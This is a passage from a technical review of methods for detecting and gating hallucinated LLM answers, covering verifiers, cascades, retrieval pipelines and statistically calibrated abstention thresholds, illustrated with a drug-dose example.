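| Jev alone | 243 | 46 | 15.9% |
| Astra alone | 218 | 28 | 11.4% |
| Both must accept | 206 | 24 | 10.4% |
| Either may accept | 255 | 50 | 16.4% |

Twenty-four unsupported claims passed both models, whereas only 6 or 7 would have if the models' mistakes on such claims were independent. Adding Jev's veto to Astra's therefore removed only 4 unsupported claims, and it also removed 12 supported ones. Some of the overlap may come from wrong or debatable labels, which would make both models look mistaken at once. Even so, the two models were far from independent when they read the same evidence, although they came from different companies and were built in different ways.

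Two verifiers can also raise the same false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had a second model review claims that a first verifier had flagged as unsupported. Human auditors judged 284 of the flags correct and 235 mistaken. The second model confirmed 234 of the correct flags, but also 113 of the mistaken ones. It flagged only 11 of 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted. A gate that blocked a claim only when both models flagged it would therefore let through 122 good claims that the first verifier would have blocked, but also 50 bad ones.

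### A composite gate

Hintsanen combines an average with a veto. The average uses three scores between 0 and 1:

- Self-consistency, A, is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- Paraphrase stability, P, is the overlap in wording between the answers to the original question and to a reworded version.
- Citation coverage, C, is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. Without any text, it is 0.

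From these, the gate computes a *support deficit*:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. It therefore releases any answer whose three scores add up to at least 1.35, so two perfect scores are enough regardless of the third.

Suppose all three samples answer the nurse's question with 40 mg (A = 1), the answer to a reworded question overlaps with the original answer by 0.8 (P = 0.8), and 60% of the answer's content words appear on the leaflet page (C = 0.6). S is then 0.2, and the gate releases the wrong dose. Replacing the leaflet word-overlap check with an entailment check wouldn't help, because even an entailment score of 0 would raise S only to 0.4, which is still below the threshold. The entailment check would block the answer if it had a veto.

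The full *composite architecture* also includes a prompt that tells the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The system abstains if the model refuses or if S is too high, so either part can veto an answer. Hintsanen compared four conditions: neither part, the instruction alone, the gate alone, and both. The 50 test questions were of five kinds, with ten of each:

- The text contained the answer.
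- The text was empty or did not contain the answer.
- Two sources gave conflicting answers.
- The text was on topic but lacked the answer.
- The question was unanswerable, and the prompt demanded a confident reply.

Only the first kind called for an answer. The table shows the share of all 50 questions on which each model gave a wrong answer or one it should have withheld.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
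|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction alone | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate alone | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The gate's main weakness was questions with conflicting sources. On its own, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer 70% of them. The models picked one source and kept to it, so their answers were consistent and used words from the text. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C, which add up to 1.39, just enough for release. The gate also helped little with questions like the nurse's, where the text is on topic but incomplete. It cut GPT-4o mini's errors on them from three in ten to two in ten, while the instruction removed all three.

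Hintsanen concludes that neither the gate nor the instruction is sufficient alone. The results support this for the gate, but only weakly for the instruction. Adding the gate to the instruction did not change the overall results for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and fixed one question in 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The gate's one advantage was that it released the answers to all ten answerable questions, whereas the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each refuse one. The composite system also refused, because either part can veto an answer. Hintsanen suggests letting the gate overrule a refusal when S is very low. But S is only 0.2 for the wrong dose of 40 mg, so this change could release that dose after the model had rightly declined to answer.

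A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no text at all, and counted every answer as a failure.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini abstained | GPT-4o abstained | GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Gate alone | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Both | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Here the gate made up for GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor compliance with the instruction. But a system that always abstained would get a perfect score on this test. Since C is 0 without a text, the gate releases an answer only if A and P add up to at least 1.35, so it would also block a true answer whose wording varied from one sample to the next.

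The evidence is also thin because a single author tested 50 handmade questions, one wording of the instruction and three OpenAI models that are now well out of date. The composite system needs about 22 model calls per question. Hintsanen describes it as a proof of concept, and proposes adding a check for conflicts between sources and learning a weight for each of the three scores instead of counting them equally.

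### Learning the weights

Bouchard and Chauhan offer a way to learn weights in UQLM, a free Python toolkit. It scores each answer in several ways, puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. To set them, the developer supplies answers marked right or wrong. The software either searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC and then picks a threshold, or searches for the weights and threshold together to get the highest F1.

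They tested the ensemble on six sets of 1,000 questions each, fitting the weights on one part of the data and measuring results on another. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the ensemble had a higher F1 than the best single score only on GSM8K (0.62 compared with 0.58). It was equal on two sets and 0.01 to 0.04 lower on the other three. This comparison favors the single scores, because the best one varied between sets and a developer would not know in advance which to choose. The ensemble's practical advantage was that its F1 was never far below that of the best single score.

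A follow-up with newer models, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), found clearer gains. It used two Gemini 2.5 models and two GPT-4o models on questions, long answers and code. It compared a weighted average of the scores with logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees trained on those scores. The two tree-based methods can learn rules such as "trust agreement only if token confidence is also high", which a weighted average cannot express.

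The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Most gains were a few hundredths, such as from 0.86 to 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of mathematics problems. The paper notes that it picked the best single score using the test results, which favours that score, but the figure of 30 also relies on taking the best of four ensembles in each case. Logistic regression was the most dependable choice and often needed only 100 to 200 marked answers. In the earlier study, however, logistic regression did worse than most of the single scores, so the best method evidently depends on the data and the scores.

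The ensembles also worked fairly well on new questions from the same field. Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on a related one. These ensembles beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, and their AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of ensembles trained on the second dataset. They did not test transfer between fields, such as from mathematics to general knowledge, or from one model's answers to another's.

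The choice of scores mattered more than their number. On the short-answer datasets, ensembles of scores that needed only the text of the answers beat the best single score of that kind in 19 of 20 cases. Ensembles of six scores based on one answer's token probabilities beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20, probably because all six summarise the same few probabilities. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the correlations between scores before adding more.

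Learned weights can reduce the influence of a poor check, but they can't catch a stable error if all the scores come from the model's own output. The weights also depend on the marked answers used for training. If few of those answers involve a general rule with a missing exception, training is unlikely to give more weight to the support score that would have caught the wrong dose.

### Cascades

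A cascade saves money by not running every check on every answer. If the checks cost c₁, c₂ and c₃, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that the first and second checks pass on, the average cost per answer is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

A cascade runs the checks in order and stops once one settles the question, so it never takes more compute than running all three. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a cascade whose first check, based on token probabilities, settled 57.4% of questions. The whole cascade used about 72% as much compute as running every check.

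The number of errors a cascade lets through depends on which of the first check's verdicts are final. With two of the independent checks from the example of 80 correct and 20 wrong candidates, selective risk is 11.4% if the first check's acceptances are final, because the cascade releases any answer that either check accepts. The second check then runs on only the 22 answers that the first rejected. If the first check's rejections are final instead, selective risk is 2.7%, but the second check runs on 78 answers. Many cascades use two thresholds, releasing answers with high scores, blocking those with low scores and passing the rest to the next check. Wrong answers that score above the upper threshold still reach the user without a second check.

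Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade of their two models. Jev classified the claims on which its confidence was high, and Astra classified the rest. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, here averaged over 11 datasets.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Leak | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
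| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra, and the differences in accuracy are too small to be meaningful with 495 claims. But it accepted more of the unsupported claims than Astra did, which matters more for a gate. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random gave a similar balanced accuracy, so Jev's confidence was of little or no use for choosing which claims to send. That confidence ranked Jev's correct verdicts above its mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.72, although Jev's probabilities separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87.

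A different kind of cascade uses a small model to write the answer, a second model to check it, and a stronger model to replace any answer the checker rejects. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, when checking answers to school mathematics problems, accepted 12% of the mistakes made by a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those made by a model with 14 billion. They suggest that better models make subtler mistakes. A developer who upgrades the answering model but keeps the same checker could therefore find that the checker catches a smaller share of the errors.

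On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4.1 as the checker cut leak from 42% to about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that a cautious system can look reliable because it passes nearly everything on to a more expensive check or a person, so any evaluation should include how much work it passes on.

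Rajput and colleagues also found that a cascade's own records can understate its error rate. In one experiment, they repeatedly retrained the small model on the corrections. The error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true error rate among answers delivered to users ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the cause is general, because any error the checker accepts is recorded as a correct answer. Such errors can be found only by marking answers independently of the checker.

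### A pipeline with tiered searches

Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a cascade that searches for evidence only when it seems necessary. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, does most of the work in four phases:

1. The model answers from memory and splits the answer into claims. If they meet the conditions set by the question, such as a date range, the model rates their reliability. A score at or above the threshold, for example 70, releases the answer at once. This is the *early exit*.
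2. Otherwise, the system identifies the subject and searches a set of trusted sources for it.
3. The model grades the documents and discards irrelevant ones. If none remain, the system returns to phase 2 and searches the open web.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, splits it into claims and scores their support. If the score meets the threshold, the system releases the answer. If not, it tries the open web, and once both searches have failed it apologises instead of answering.

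The early exit makes the model's rating of its own answer final. If the nurse's model had learned the adult limit but not the exception, it could rate "40 mg" highly and release it without searching the leaflet. If it did search and found only the first page, the document grader might well keep that page as relevant. Only the support check in phase 4 would then be left to catch the wrong dose.

Haque and colleagues ran the pipeline on questions from five datasets. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the pipeline's answers with those Llama gave from memory alone.

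| Questions | Number | Pipeline preferred | Tie | Memory preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA (who held a role when) | 86 | 84% | 12% | 5% |
| MMLU Global Facts (statistics) | 50 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| FreshQA (current events) | 150 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 150 | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| HaluEval (general) | 150 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The TimeQA figures leave out 64 questions because the search service's quota had run out. The pipeline helped most with specific dates and numbers, which a small model is least likely to remember. On HaluEval, the pipeline took the early exit for 20% of the questions. The comparison figures are one model's preferences, not error rates, and the baseline model had no search, so search alone might explain most of the gain. The pipeline's answers still contained unsupported claims, ranging from 14% of claims on TimeQA to 33% on MMLU Global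 Facts, although the paper attributes part of the 33% to small differences in units and dates.

Of the 65 cases where the judge preferred the answer from memory, about 30 involved questions that the model answered well without help, and about 14 involved questions with a false premise or no available answer. For example, when asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the pipeline found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed it as his second, though it was his first. On TimeQA, the pipeline sometimes inferred that a person had held a role from facts about a different period of that person's life.

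In such cases the pipeline had already graded the documents and scored the claims, but both steps start from the question as asked. Reports of the 2022 win are relevant to Messi and the World Cup, and they support most of the answer's claims. Haque and colleagues propose also checking, before any search, whether the question's premise is valid. This check would need its own reliable facts to recognise the mistake about Messi.

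## Setting thresholds to keep errors below a target

Most gates release an answer when its score passes a threshold, such as 70 in Haque and colleagues' pipeline. Such a threshold puts no limit on how many of the released answers are wrong. To establish a limit, a developer needs a *calibration set*, a sample of questions like those users will ask, with the system's answers marked right or wrong.

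Choosing the lowest threshold at which the released answers in a calibration set contain few enough errors does not guarantee that the true error rate is below the target. One reason is that a small sample can contain few errors by chance. A gate with a true selective risk of 10% will release 20 answers without an error about 12% of the time. Trying several thresholds and picking the one with the best result increases the chance of being misled. If a developer tried ten unrelated gates, all with a true risk of 10%, at least one would release 20 answers without an error about 73% of the time. The effect is smaller for thresholds on a single score, because they release many of the same answers, but it is still present.

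### Testing one threshold

Suppose the developer fixes a threshold before looking at the calibration set and wants to show that selective risk is below 5%. If the true risk were 5%, each released answer would be right with probability 0.95, and n independent answers would all be right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So if the gate releases 59 calibration answers and all are right, the developer can claim a risk below 5% at 95% confidence, because a gate with a risk of 5% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

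The same reasoning covers samples with errors in them. If e of the n released answers are wrong and the target is α, the *p-value* is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors when the true risk is exactly α:

p = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to e

The gate passes if p is at most δ, the highest chance the developer will accept of approving a gate that misses the target. With the target error rate α and δ both at 5%, passing requires at least 59 released answers if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, and 124 if two are wrong. With α at 1%, it requires at least 299 answers with no errors.

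These counts include only released answers, so a gate with 78% coverage needs about 76 marked questions to reach 59. Even a good gate with a true risk of 2% has only a 30% chance of releasing 59 answers without an error, so in practice a developer needs a much larger set than the minimum.

### Testing several thresholds

Testing ten thresholds at 5% each can raise the chance that at least one bad threshold passes above 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of thresholds tested, so each of the ten must pass at 0.5%. This raises the number of error-free answers needed from 59 to 104.

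*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general method. The developer lists the candidate rules in advance, computes a p-value for each, and corrects for multiple tests. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule that passes has a true risk no higher than α. The developer can then choose any rule that passed, such as the one with the highest coverage on the same data. If none passes, the method returns no rule.

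Dividing δ among a thousand thresholds would make each test very hard to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also describe *fixed-sequence testing*, which tests the rules in an order chosen beforehand, usually strictest first, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ, because the procedure can approve a bad rule only if it approves the earliest bad rule in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, one unlucky failure near the start prevents the procedure from approving any later rule.

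### An average over questions

The 95% confidence in these tests refers to the calibration set. At worst, about one set in twenty could result in approving a gate whose risk is above the target. The 95% is not the chance that any one released answer is right.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the loss averaged over the distribution of test questions, so meeting a target overall does not limit the error rate within a particular group. Suppose a hospital's gate releases 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, which meets a 5% target. If 60 of the answers concern patients with kidney disease, all 50 errors could be among them, and 83% of the answers a nurse relied on for those patients would be wrong. A developer who wants to limit the error rate for kidney patients has to test the gate on enough questions about them.

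### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use a different argument and need fewer marked answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, scored each answer by how many of ten further samples agreed with it. They then set the threshold at the lowest value for which

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions and w is the number for which the gate releases a wrong answer. With 99 questions and a target of 5%, w can be at most 4. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next user's question as an error in advance. The method assumes that this question and the calibration questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so the new question is no more likely than the others to be among the errors.

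Nineteen questions without a released error are enough for a 5% target, compared with 59 released answers for the binomial test. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set can have a risk above 5%.

It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, the measure Şenol used, rather than selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. A gate that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% target, although its selective risk is 50%. The mathematics requires a measure that never rises as the threshold rises, and selective risk can rise.

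The difference matters in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' results. They tested an early Gemini Pro model on questions about when a person could have been somewhere, with a target of 10%. With the answer's log-probability as the score and 3,200 calibration samples, the gate released wrong answers to 8.4% of questions and abstained on 21.9%. That meets the target but implies a selective risk of about 10.8%, meaning that about 10.8% of the released answers were wrong. With agreement between samples as the score, the gate released wrong answers to 6.5% of questions and abstained on 11.2%, for a selective risk of about 7.3%.

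They also tested stricter versions, designed to meet the target with 95% confidence, but some of the published figures suggest a fault in the implementation. With ten calibration answers, one version released wrong answers to 12.3% of questions on average. Even if all ten answers were correct, its formula would give an upper bound on the error rate of 34% or more, so the gate should have abstained every time.

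*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of average guarantee. It divides the calibration data into G batches and takes resampled or randomly weighted averages within each, which makes the threshold vary less from one calibration set to the next. The correction for the new question becomes 1/(G + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 batches, regardless of how many answers each batch contains.

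### Fixing coverage first

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that users need a limit on errors among the answers they receive, not among all questions. Their method first fixes coverage, the share of questions the model answers. With 99 calibration questions and a desired coverage of 80%, the threshold is the 80th-lowest uncertainty score. If the questions are exchangeable and no scores tie, the next question's score has exactly an 80% chance of falling at or below the threshold.

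Bayes' rule then gives the share of released answers that are correct:

share correct = completeness × overall accuracy / coverage

The published bound uses a cautious estimate of completeness and adds 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. But it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, although the measured accuracy also varies by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 75% gets 80 or more out of 100 questions right about 15% of the time. The bound is therefore an estimate of correctness, not a confidence limit like the one from the binomial test. In one experiment, measured correctness still stayed above the bound at every threshold shown.

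The "geometry" in the title refers to the score, for which Xu and colleagues take three measurements inside the model. These are how much the parts of the network thought to store facts contribute to the hidden state, how far those parts turn its direction, and how close the hidden state lies to the typical direction for correct answers. A trained classifier uses these measurements to adjust the token probabilities. On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity, which involves no training. The answers released under this method were 75.0% correct on average, the best result among the methods compared. A quarter of the released answers were still wrong, which shows that a sound procedure for setting thresholds can do little for a weak model.

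### PriceCheck

Lee and colleagues designed PriceCheck to help developers who can test only a few rules choose which ones to test. It measures the completeness, leak and cost of each check, predicts how combinations of checks will behave, and then runs a Learn-then-Test procedure on a short list of combinations.

They used the 2,326 answers described earlier, which five fine-tuned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model produced for competition mathematics problems. The costs below are for one run of each check.

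| Check | Completeness | Leak | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solution, 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 5,384 |
| Fresh solution, 1.7B model | 79.5% | 10.6% | 4,801 |
| Backward probe, 8B | 70.1% | 10.8% | 1,034 |
| Backward probe, 4B | 73.1% | 13.8% | 1,034 |
| Backward probe, 1.7B | 63.9% | 12.5% | 1,034 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 72.5% | 54.5% | 0 |
| Average log-probability | 61.9% | 30.3% | 0 |

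In a backward probe, one model receives the problem and a proposed answer and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. A second model continues from that reasoning and gives its own answer. The check passes if the two answers match. Token counts understate how much processor time a smaller model saves. By the paper's estimates, a fresh solution takes about 8.2 seconds of processor time with the 8B model and 4.0 seconds with the 1.7B model, while a probe with the 8B model takes 1.1 seconds.

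PriceCheck combines repeated runs in four ways:

- A *threshold* runs the probe three times and releases the answer if enough of the runs agree with it.
- *Unanimity* releases the answer if the first N fresh solutions all agree with it.
- A *race* keeps generating fresh solutions until k of them agree, and releases the answer, or until j disagree, and abstains.
- A *cascade* runs a cheap check three times, releases the answer if all three runs agree, abstains if none does, and otherwise starts a race.

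If p is the chance that one run agrees with the answer, and the runs are independent, unanimity accepts the answer with probability pᴺ. For a race, let f(k, j) be the probability of release when k more agreements or j more disagreements would end it. The next run either agrees or disagrees, so

f(k, j) = p × f(k − 1, j) + (1 − p) × f(k, j − 1)

with f(0, j) = 1 and f(k, 0) = 0. A cascade accepts with probability

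P(all three agree) + P(one or two agree) × f(k, j)

where the first two probabilities use the rates of the cheap check and f uses those of the fresh solutions. Working through each formula once with completeness and once with leak gives the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and from those the expected coverage and selective risk.

A race to three with the 8B model stops after three agreements or three disagreements. It takes at most five runs, so an answer passes if at least three of five would agree. A correct answer has a 0.802 chance of agreement on each run and passes about 94% of the time. For a wrong answer, the chance per run is 0.09, and it passes about 0.6% of the time. Since 4.26% of the answers were wrong before the race, it should release about 90% of all answers with a selective risk of 0.03%.

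### Why repeated runs are not independent

The actual race did much worse. It released 79.6% of the answers on the one test in which PriceCheck selected it, and 0.54% of those answers were wrong. The published counts for two other rules allow a comparison over the whole set.

| Rule | Correct accepted, if independent | Correct accepted, measured | Wrong accepted, if independent | Wrong accepted, measured |
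|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fresh solutions, all agree | 52% | 75% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| Race to two agreements or three disagreements | 97% | 83% | 4.3% | 10.1% |

The formulas fail because 80.2% and 9.0% are averages over easy and hard problems. If fresh solutions always reach the correct answer on 80% of problems and never on the rest, each of these rules accepts 80% of the correct answers, however many runs it uses. Likewise, if 9% of the wrong answers are stable errors, no amount of re-solving will catch them. Real problems lie between this extreme and full independence.

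Cascades have a similar problem because the cases the first check leaves undecided are harder than average. On those cases, the race accepted correct answers 23 percentage points less often than it did overall, and wrong answers 5.4 points more often.

PriceCheck allows for some of this by letting the rate for repeated probes vary between answers. Its predictions, based on rates estimated from 100 marked answers, ranked 118 combinations by coverage almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97). For cascades, predicted coverage was off by about 3 points on average. The 100 answers had to include at least eight wrong ones, and at an error rate of 4.26%, a developer would have to mark nearly 190 answers on average to find that many. Predicted selective risk was off by about 1 point, which is too much when the target is 1.5%, so Lee and colleagues use the predictions only to choose which rules to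 test.

### How PriceCheck performed

The final list had 23 rules. With a target of 1.5% and the Bonferroni correction, a rule with no errors needs at least 406 released answers to pass. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on 15 splits of the data. Five splits held back all the answers from one version of the model for testing, and the other ten held back half of the problems. At least one rule passed on every split, and the software picked the passing rule with the highest coverage. The selected rules released an average of 76.1% of the test answers, and selective risk stayed below 1.5% on all 15 splits.

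The researchers applied the same test to thresholds on other scores. In the table, a split counts as zero coverage if no threshold passed, and the results for each competing method use the better of the two sets of thresholds tried for it. The last column shows the wrong answers among those released when every method releases the same number.

| Method | Splits passed | Mean coverage | Wrong answers kept |
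|---|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck | 15 | 76.1% | 44 |
| Model prompted to judge the answer | 15 | 71.9% | 60 |
| Reward model that scores each step | 15 | 66.6% | 97 |
| Math-Shepherd, an older step-scoring model | 2 | 7.6% | 164 |
| Reward model that scores the whole solution | 3 | 10.2% | 195 |
| Answering model's average log-probability | 0 | 0% | 295 |
| Answering model's probability of "Yes" | 0 | 0% | 372 |

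PriceCheck's lead over the judge is modest, and at a looser target of 2% the judge released more answers (80.8% compared with 78.9%). PriceCheck also generated about 15,000 tokens for each answer it checked. Much of its advantage comes from solving the problem again. An ordinary score based on the share of three fresh solutions that agreed gave 72.2% coverage for slightly more tokens, so stopping the race early added about 4 points of coverage.

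None of the rules chosen for highest coverage was a cascade. When the software instead looked for the rule that used the least processor time with at least 60% coverage, on three of the five splits by model version it chose a cascade that began with the 1.7B model. Over the whole set, a similar cascade used about 30% less processor time than the race to two agreements or three disagreements.

Stricter targets need more data than some splits have. To pass at a 0.5% target, a rule needs 1,224 released answers without an error. The ten splits by problem each had fewer than 1,170 calibration answers, so no rule could have passed on them. The rule requiring four unanimous solutions passed on the other five splits.

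Lee and colleagues also ran a harder version of the experiment, using one third of the problems to choose the list of rules, another third to test them and the last to measure the results. A rule passed at a 1.5% target in only 10 of 20 repeats, partly because the calibration sets were smaller. They chose 1.5% as their main target because it was the strictest level at which half of these repeats succeeded, so reporting 15 out of 15 somewhat favours the method.

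### What breaks the guarantee

Every guarantee here assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions. Lee and colleagues tested the same 8B check on a second mathematics benchmark, Minerva, where 62.5% of the answers were correct. Completeness was slightly higher than before, at 84.2%, but leak rose from 9.0% to 43.5%. Releasing every answer that matched one fresh solution would leave a selective risk of about 24% on Minerva, compared with 0.5% on the original problems. If a hospital calibrated its gate on questions about common drugs and then used it in a specialist ward, selective risk could rise in a similar way without the scores showing it.

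Updating the model has the same effect, even if the new model is better, because it makes different mistakes. The leak measured for the old model may not apply to them, as Rajput and colleagues found. Changing the prompt, the document collection or the model that performs a check also requires a new calibration test.

Wrong labels can make a bad gate pass. If the true error rate is 8% and the marker misses half the errors, the error rate measured on the calibration set will be about 4%. Someone who marked the nurse's answer against the first page of the leaflet would record 40 mg as correct. Automatic marking also makes mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers to the scheduling questions by hand and found that a standard measure of word overlap had marked 45 of them wrongly, while a language model had marked 4 wrongly. They calculated that even with the language model's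 marking, the measured error rate could be up to 5 points below the true one. A gate that seemed to meet a 5% target might therefore have an error rate of 10%.

Related calibration items make the sample look larger than it is. If 59 released answers are about ten rewordings of each of six questions, they provide little more evidence than six answers would. PriceCheck's data have this weakness, because the 2,326 answers cover only 492 problems, and answers to the same problem tended to be right or wrong together (a correlation of 0.45). For the race to two agreements or three disagreements, the usual 95% upper limit on selective risk over the whole set is 0.91%. Adjusting for the number of separate problems raises it to 1.64%, which is above the target, so the paper describes its tests as nominal. The test answers did have low error rates, but the 15 splits reuse the same answers and are not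 15 separate confirmations.

Finally, Learn-then-Test lets a developer choose only among rules listed before seeing the calibration answers. A developer who sees all ten fail and then adds an eleventh to fit the same data is tuning by eye again. Lee and colleagues tried two shortcuts at the 0.5% target. One accepted any rule whose error rate on the calibration set met the target, and the other used p-values without correcting for the number of rules. Each approved a rule on every split, including some rules whose error rate exceeded the target on the test answers. The corrected test approved a rule on only a third of the splits, and none of those rules exceeded the target. A developer can experiment freely on one set of marked answers and keep another untouched for the final test.

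## What happens to a blocked answer, and what blocking costs

When a gate blocks an answer, the system can abstain, but it can often do something more useful, depending on what went wrong. Suppose a gate blocks the nurse's dose of 40 mg. The manufacturer may never have set a limit for severe kidney disease, so the question has no answer. The limit may be in section 4.2, which the search missed. Or the model may have had section 4.2 in its input and misread it. A second search would help if the first one missed the section, but not if the limit doesn't exist.

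### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether the same signals reveal both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered 240 to 300 questions from the SelfAware benchmark, half of them unanswerable. Wagner trained simple classifiers on either the answer's token probabilities or the model's hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models.

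| Input to the classifier | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Token probabilities carried little information about whether a question had an answer, partly because the models were weak. They got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their answers to unanswerable questions.

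The near-perfect results for hidden states are also misleading. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in topic and vocabulary, and a classifier that used only the questions' wording reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. Hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.73, wording 0.59, and token probabilities 0.50 to 0.58.

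In another test, Wagner changed only the country in the question, comparing well-known countries with ones such as Comoros that the models didn't reliably know about. Internal signals scored 0.80 to 1.00 and output uncertainty scored 0.42 to 0.55, on 28 to 59 groups of items. But Comoros does have a capital, so this test measures whether the model lacks a fact, not whether the question has an answer.

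A gate can set a separate threshold for each signal. With Llama 3.1 8B, such a gate released 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test, compared with 5 for a gate that used confidence alone. Both gates passed a statistical test for answering at most 15% of unanswerable questions and releasing at most half of the wrong answers. A trained combination of the two signals released 13, so the evidence for using both signals is stronger than the evidence for giving each its own threshold.

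### Choosing a response

| Why the gate blocked the answer | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer set no limit for kidney patients | Say so, and refer the nurse to a pharmacist |
| The question assumes something false | Correct the assumption |
| The limit depends on the stage of kidney disease | Ask which stage the patient has |
| Section 4.2 is missing from the input | Search again, or load the whole leaflet |
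| One remark in a useful answer lacks support | Remove the remark |
| The model has section 4.2 but its answers disagree | Pass the question to a stronger model or a person |

When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions with false premises, but also to 57% of the sound ones. Giving this instruction only when the hidden-state classifier flagged a possible problem lowered the rates to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the share of objections that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. A justified objection can still contain a wrong correction. When the instruction was given with every question, an NLI model matched only about half of the explicit objections to false premises with the benchmark's corrections.

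When evidence is missing, the model may need more text instead of a better search. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers and cites the page it used. The original version selected four pages from each paper. In 45 cases, none of the four was the right page. The model cited no page in 14 of these cases and a wrong page in 24. In the other 7, a list of the paper's tables and figures helped it cite the right page. Chauhan then gave the model the whole paper, typically about 19,000 tokens. A drug leaflet would often fit too, so section 4.2 would no longer depend on the search.

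Removing a claim can make an answer more dangerous. Suppose the answer is "Adults can take up to 40 mg a day. Patients with severe kidney disease need less", and the gate deletes the second sentence because it finds no support for it. The remaining sentence is true and would pass the support check, but a nurse whose patient has severe kidney disease could easily take 40 mg as that patient's limit. The gate therefore needs to recheck an edited answer for relevance as well as support.

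Some abstentions are complete answers. For example, "The manufacturer gives no limit for this condition" may be all a nurse needs to know. *READY or Not* (2026) distinguishes a correct verdict that something cannot be determined from a decision to send a completed result to a human reviewer.

### Looking up information after an abstention

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, used abstentions to decide when to look something up. GPT-5.5 wrote out its reasoning on 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions without choosing answers, then used that reasoning to judge each of the 3,996 options true, false or unknown. If it marked any option unknown, the software looked that option up in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and the model judged all the options for that question again.

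| | Before lookup | After lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Options judged correctly | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| Options given a definite verdict (coverage) | 97.6% | 99.5% |
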